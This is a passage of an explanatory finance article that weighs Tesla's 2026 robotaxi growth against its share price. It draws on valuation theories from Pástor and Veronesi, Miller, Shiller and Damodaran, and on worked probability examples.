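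Tesla also addressed part of the complaint about secrecy. It now publishes unsupervised mileage for each city every week, so its figures are more up to date than Waymo's quarterly ones. It still has not disclosed how often its remote staff have to help, which determines how many people Tesla must employ as the fleet grows.

The argument that Tesla had driven too little to demonstrate safety is weaker but still partly right. An average American driver would have about 20 police-reported crashes in 10 million miles, so Tesla has now driven enough for a meaningful comparison of ordinary crashes, but not of deaths. A fair test of deaths requires about 240 million miles without one. At July's pace, Tesla would have needed more than 70 years to drive that far. At 1.61 million miles a week, it would need a little under three years, and the old miles would count only if the software changed little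 in that time.

The fleet's growth did least to address the criticism about money. The milestones Tesla announced in the autumn cover cars, cities and miles but not fares or profit, so outsiders have to estimate those. At 230,400 miles a day, the fleet would drive about 84 million miles in a year. If passengers pay $1.60 a mile for two-thirds of those miles, and every mile costs $0.65 to drive, as in the earlier example of a single car, Tesla would take in about $90 million a year and keep about $35 million before paying for the cars, research and head office.

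Analysts expected Tesla's total revenue for 2026 to be about $106 billion, so even at December's pace the robotaxis would bring in less than 0.1% of it. A fleet ten times larger, with well over 10,000 busy cars, would still bring in less than 1%.

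## Can a share price reasonably run so far ahead of the business?

A share price can reasonably be far higher than a company's current profits alone would justify, because shareholders also own its future profits. Tesla's price in 2026 could therefore be reasonable, depending on how likely robotaxis are to succeed and how much each one would earn. In July, investors had little evidence about either.

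### Paying for future profits

Fortune (2025) calculated in October 2025 what Tesla would be worth if investors paid only for the profits it was already making. Tesla had earned $3.6 billion from its core business in twelve months. At 30 times earnings, then the average for the S&P 500, that came to $108 billion. Tesla's market value was $1.46 trillion, so about 93% of the price was for profits that didn't exist yet.

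A gap like this doesn't prove that investors have made a mistake. Shares in a drug company with one promising medicine are worth something even if the company has no profits.

Even a small chance of a very large business can be worth a lot. Suppose a successful Tesla robotaxi business would be worth $10 trillion in today's money. A 10% chance of that is worth $1 trillion, even though the business would most likely fail. A shareholder who owns many different companies can accept those odds.

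Small probabilities are very hard to estimate. Nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance by looking at a few dozen robotaxis, yet in Tesla's case the difference is worth $500 billion.

The success that investors expect also has to be possible. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, the New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran warns of a "big market delusion", in which investors in each of several companies assume that their company will win a large share of a new market. Each assumption may be plausible, but the market isn't big enough for all of them to be right.

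Damodaran was writing about AI companies, but the same check works for robotaxis. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to make $150 billion of gross profit worldwide in 2035. At 25 times that profit, all robotaxi companies together would be worth $3.75 trillion. If Wolfe Research's $2.75 trillion for Tesla's robotaxis is a value for 2035, Tesla would account for 73% of the total, leaving $1 trillion for Waymo, the Chinese companies and everyone else.

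### Why uncertainty can make shares worth more

In 2003 two economists at the University of Chicago, Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, argued that uncertainty about a company's growth rate is a reason to pay more for its shares. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) counts their later work among the most successful attempts to explain the internet boom without simply saying that investors went crazy.

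The argument starts from a standard formula for a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate forever:

price ÷ next year's dividend = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*),

where *r* is the return that investors require and *g* is the growth rate. If *r* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the shares are worth 20 times the dividend. Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The average is still 5%, but the shares are worth 12.5 times the dividend in the bad case and 50 times in the good one. The average of those is 31.25, so the uncertainty has made the shares 56% more valuable.

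The effect doesn't depend on a company growing at 8% forever, which no company does. The table shows a company that makes $1 billion of profit today and grows for ten years. The average growth rate is 30% in every row.

| What investors believe about growth | Expected profit after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Certainly 30% a year | $13.8 billion |
| 20% or 40% a year, equally likely | $17.6 billion |
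| 10% or 50% a year, equally likely | $30.1 billion |

If investors pay the same multiple and require the same return in each case, the shares in the last row are worth 2.2 times as much as those in the first. Ten years of fast growth add much more to profit than ten years of slow growth take away.

The argument also implies that shares can fall as investors learn more, even if the news is not bad on average. If the investors in the last row found out that growth would be exactly 30%, the shares would lose 54% of their value. Tesla's shares set their record in December 2025, before the public could ride without an employee on board, and were cheaper a year later, when Tesla had more than a thousand cars without an employee on board. Sensible investors could have produced that pattern by becoming more certain how large the business would be, but so could investors who had paid too much.

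Pástor and Veronesi (2009) offer another explanation for booms and crashes in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. They assume that a new technology starts out so small that its failure would hurt hardly anyone. Investors can spread that risk across many companies, so they accept a modest return and pay high prices. Good news then pushes prices higher. But once the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, everyone's wealth depends on it, and spreading the risk no longer helps. Investors then demand a higher return, so prices fall.

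In hindsight, the price chart looks like a bubble, although no one in the model made a mistake. Pástor and Veronesi found that prices of American railway shares before the Civil War and internet shares up to 2002 followed patterns that fit their model. They also noted that historians study the technologies that succeeded, while investors at the time couldn't know which ones would.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026) challenge this second explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They show that with the original settings, the model produces a bubble only if the date of the adoption decision is fixed in advance. When companies can adopt the technology at any time, bubbles aren't a natural result. They also found no sign of the mechanism's distinctive pattern in the dot-com data. Robotaxis were probably still too small a part of the economy in 2026 for this kind of risk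 to explain much of Tesla's fall.

Their criticism doesn't change the arithmetic of uncertain growth, but the effect of that uncertainty on real share prices is hard to measure. Cremers and Yan tested the idea and reported results that seemed to count against it. In *Uncertainty and Valuations* (2016), Pastor and Veronesi rejected the test but agreed that economists need to think harder about measurement. This is a serious weakness in Tesla's case, because an investor who assumes enough uncertainty can justify almost any price, so the argument can't show that a particular price is right.

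### When optimists set the price

The economist Edward Miller described in 1977 how a share can become too expensive even if investors are right on average. People who think the share is cheap buy it, while most who think it is expensive don't own it, so their opinion has little effect on the price.

Suppose 1,000 investors can each buy one share of a company that has issued 250. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly from $100 to $500, with an average of $300. The 250 most optimistic investors end up with the shares, and the least optimistic of them thinks they are worth $400, so that is the price. If the investors disagreed more, with estimates spread evenly from $0 to $600, the price would rise to $450 even though the average would still be $300.

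Short selling counteracts this. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later for less. If each pessimist in the first example could short one share, the price would fall to $250, because it would take 625 buyers to hold the original 250 shares and the 375 borrowed ones. Miller's argument therefore holds only if something keeps the pessimists from selling short, such as a high fee for borrowing shares.

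Borrowing Tesla shares was cheap in 2026. ORTEX's *Tesla (TSLA) Short Interest* put the average fee at 0.31% a year on 5 November, or $31 a year on $10,000 of borrowed shares. That is one day's fee, but there is little reason to think it was much higher earlier in the year, because few shares were being borrowed. *Tesla Bear Bets Hit Record Low* (Sri, 2026) reported in March that only 1.6% of the shares were sold short. According to Equibles, the number sold short rose from about 61 million in mid-March to 75 million in mid-May, still only 2% of the total.

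Tesla's history also counts against high fees as the explanation. The fee for borrowing its shares fell to the normal level in November 2018 for the first time in more than five years, according to Pierson's *It has never been easier to short Tesla, any takers?* (2018). If high fees had been holding the price up, the price should then have fallen. Instead, it rose more than tenfold between December 2019 and April 2021 (Advisor Perspectives, *Making Sense of Tesla's Run-up*, 2021).

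That rise also shows the larger risk of shorting Tesla, which is being wrong or too early. Someone who shorted $100 of Tesla shares at the start of December 2019 and held the position would have lost about $959 by the end of April 2021, whereas a buyer of $100 of shares can lose at most $100. Fortune (2025) put short sellers' total losses since Tesla's stock-market listing in 2010 at $64.5 billion, even after they made $16 billion when the shares fell in early 2025.

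Betting against Tesla's shares paid off for a while in 2026. Webull cited an estimate that short sellers were about $9.08 billion ahead on paper by late July. But a short seller who was right about robotaxis could still have lost a lot of money in late November, when hopes of a merger with SpaceX lifted the shares.

So Miller's argument works for Tesla only in a weaker form, in which fear of large losses keeps pessimists from short selling. The low level of short selling fits that, but it also fits the simpler explanation that few investors thought the shares were badly overpriced. Many sceptics also don't need to borrow shares, because they can sell the ones they already own.

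### A good story

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, has argued that popular stories drive markets and spread like diseases. A story keeps spreading as long as people pick it up faster than others lose interest. How far it spreads depends on how good it is to tell, which has little to do with whether it is true.

A car that earns money while its owner sleeps is an appealing story, and Musk's fame helps him tell it. He can also change the story before anyone has fully tested the old one. Saleem (2025), in *Dean of Valuation Aswath Damodaran Tells Why He Sold Tesla (TSLA) Shares*, quotes Damodaran as saying that if any chief executive could "reframe an electric car company into a robotics company", it was Musk. The Daily Upside (2026) took the shares' record high that December as a sign that investors had accepted the new description.

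Shiller's idea is hard to test on a single company. People tell stories about successful products too, and Tesla's critics have their own stories. The theory gives no way to measure how much of a $400 share price comes from the story and how much from a sensible forecast.

Damodaran gets around this by asking whether a story is complete. In a June 2026 interview about SpaceX, reproduced in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, he explained, "I don't get value from having a big market." An investor also has to explain why this company will win customers from its rivals and how much it will make on each sale. Tesla's autumn growth improved the part of the robotaxi story about whether the cars can drive alone, but the parts about fares, costs and competition are still mostly missing.

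### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Damodaran also calculated how fast Tesla would have to grow to justify its market value on 20 November 2025. If its profit margin stayed at 5.31%, its revenue would have to grow by 86.4% a year, to more than $2.2 trillion in five years. He thought this was "pushing the limits of possibility", even with robots and self-driving cars.

He accepted that a Tesla optimist can reasonably reply that new businesses could bring much higher profit margins. The table shows roughly how much that would help. It starts from the profit implied by Damodaran's figures, about $117 billion a year, and ignores any change in how much Tesla would have to invest.

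| Profit as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.31% | $2.2 trillion | 86% |
| 15% | $780 billion | 51% |
| 25% | $470 billion | 37% |
| 40% | $290 billion | 24% |

Tesla made a slow start. Analysts expected its 2026 revenue to be less than 10% above the figure Damodaran seems to have started from, and its profit margin fell to 3.9% in the second quarter. The slides for his analysis, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, say that an investor who counted on 20% growth and got 10% must be willing to revisit the story and admit the mistake. By that standard, Tesla's shareholders should revisit the story, although robotaxi revenue would naturally come late in the five years.

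To become more positive, Damodaran would need to see fast revenue growth and wider margins in Tesla's accounts. A larger fleet would matter to him only if it led to those.

Damodaran has been wrong about Tesla before. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* recounts that he sold his shares in January 2020, just before the tenfold rise, and later admitted he was wrong. In *Dissent and Debate* (2023), he mentioned readers who brought up his "history of undershooting" with the company. In March 2025 he valued the shares at about $150, according to The Irish Times' *Howard Lutnick is wrong about ‘unbelievable’, ‘cheap’ Tesla* (2025). Their lowest close of 2026 was still twice that. A high price doesn't refute an estimate of value, but anyone who holds missed forecasts against Musk should apply the same standard to the sceptics.

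Tiarsmith (2026), in *Eisman*, reported in September that Steve Eisman, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called Tesla's valuation crazy unless one believes that its robotaxi business will "conquer the world". That is too strong as a general rule, since Morgan Stanley reached a $415 share-price target with only $125 of it from robotaxis. However, much of the rest depended on other new businesses.

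Gary Black, who runs the investment firm The Future Fund, made a narrower objection. According to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026), he thinks Wall Street doubts Tesla's future market share rather than the growth of robotaxis, because self-driving will "quickly become a commodity". If several companies sell the same ride, they will compete on price until little profit remains.

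Tesla would have evidence against Black's argument if it kept its customers without cutting fares in a city where Waymo also has plenty of cars, most obviously Austin. A larger fleet wouldn't be enough, since a commodity business can grow quickly and still earn very little. Tesla could also make money from a commodity if its costs were much lower than everyone else's, as ARK expects with the Cybercab.

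### How much should the missed forecasts count?

Musk's missed forecasts should lower an investor's confidence in Tesla's robotaxis, but less than one might think, because he would probably have missed his deadlines even if the technology was going to work.

Suppose an investor gave Tesla's approach a 50% chance of eventually working at large scale. Musk sets such early dates that he might have an 80% chance of missing one badly even if the approach works, and a 100% chance if it doesn't. A miss then lowers the odds of it working from 1:1 to 0.8:1, or a 44% chance. Three unrelated misses would lower the chance to 34%. But Musk's misses share a cause, his optimism, so the second and third should count for less than the first.

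They should have a larger effect on when an investor expects the profits to arrive. In the earlier $1 trillion example, a five-year delay cut the value by 38% even though the odds of success stayed the same.

The autumn growth is stronger evidence than the missed deadlines. Suppose Tesla had a 60% chance of running more than a thousand driverless cars by December 2026 if its approach works on a large scale, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Seeing those cars then multiplies the odds that the approach works by four. The investor who put the probability at 44% should raise it to 76%, and even one who put it at 34% should raise it to 67%.

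These inputs are guesses, and a sceptic could assume that a thousand cars were only twice as likely if Tesla's approach works as if it doesn't. The investor at 44% would then move to 62%, which still more than makes up for one missed deadline. The cars are stronger evidence because it is hard to run a thousand driverless cars every day with bad software, whereas Musk can miss a deadline whether or not the software is any good.

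All this concerns only whether the cars can drive, not whether they can make money.

The share price doesn't show a large gain in confidence. If robotaxis were worth $125 a share at odds of 44%, they should be worth about $214 at 76%. Yet after the merger talks ended in December, the shares were cheaper than in early July. Investors may have already expected the fleet to grow, or they may have become more confident about the driving but less confident about the profit or Tesla's other businesses.

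### What can one day's price move show?

Tesla's shares jumped after it launched about ten robotaxis in one city in June 2025, and fell in July 2026 despite unexpectedly strong car sales. The contrast suggests investors cared more about robotaxis than about cars, but it doesn't show whether they were right to.

The June jump added about $100 billion to Tesla's market value. If a successful robotaxi business would be worth $2 trillion in today's money, investors only had to raise their estimate of its chance of success by five percentage points. That is a reasonable response to a smooth launch. It would be just as reasonable if they had gone from 50% to 55% when the true chance was 10%, so the share price can be far too high both before and after a reasonable jump.

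Price moves also depend on what investors already expected. The shares fell when the Cybercab began carrying passengers, but Tesla had long been talking about the car, so the fall doesn't mean investors thought the Cybercab made Tesla less valuable.

A share price often moves for several reasons at once. Henson blamed the fall of 23 July 2026 on weak near-term profits. Tesla had just earned 20 cents a share less than forecast. Even if that happened every quarter, the shortfall would be 80 cents a year, or $20 a share at 25 times earnings. The shares fell by about $54. The other $34 or so must have come from lower hopes for the future, unless investors applied Tesla's usual very high multiple to the missing 80 cents. At about 68 times earnings, the profit shortfall would explain the whole fall.

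Those hopes include Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as well as robotaxis. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* reports that the shares rose after the fourth-quarter results, when Tesla announced plans to take its robotaxis to more cities and to mass-produce Optimus, so the rise can't be divided between the two. Wayt's *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* reports that Musk was cautious about both the robots and unsupervised driving on another call, so a fall after that call would be just as hard to attribute to either one.

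Hopes of a merger with SpaceX were also affecting the price well before Musk confirmed the talks in October. In June, Fortune (2026) called a merger a great deal for Tesla's shareholders and a terrible one for SpaceX's. On the July earnings call, Musk declined to discuss combining the companies but then listed the many ways they overlapped (Fortune, 2026). INDmoney, an investor site, wrote that RBC Capital had built a SpaceX takeover premium of 25% to 30% into its Tesla price target. If RBC's $500 target in July included this premium, the target without a merger was $385 to $400, slightly below the share price.

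SpaceX going public in June may also have pushed Tesla's shares down. Bloomberg News (2026) suggested at the time that some investors were selling Tesla shares to buy SpaceX. If those sales explain part of the fall in Tesla's shares that month, that part was unrelated to how well the taxis were driving.

The wider market explains some of Tesla's falls but not others. In spring 2026 the S&P 500 reached a record while Tesla was more than 20% below its own, so that fall was specific to Tesla. In the week to 20 November, by contrast, technology shares in general fell sharply. To estimate how investors value Tesla's robotaxis, one would at least need to subtract the movement of similar companies, and what remained would still reflect the merger, the robots and the profit margins too.
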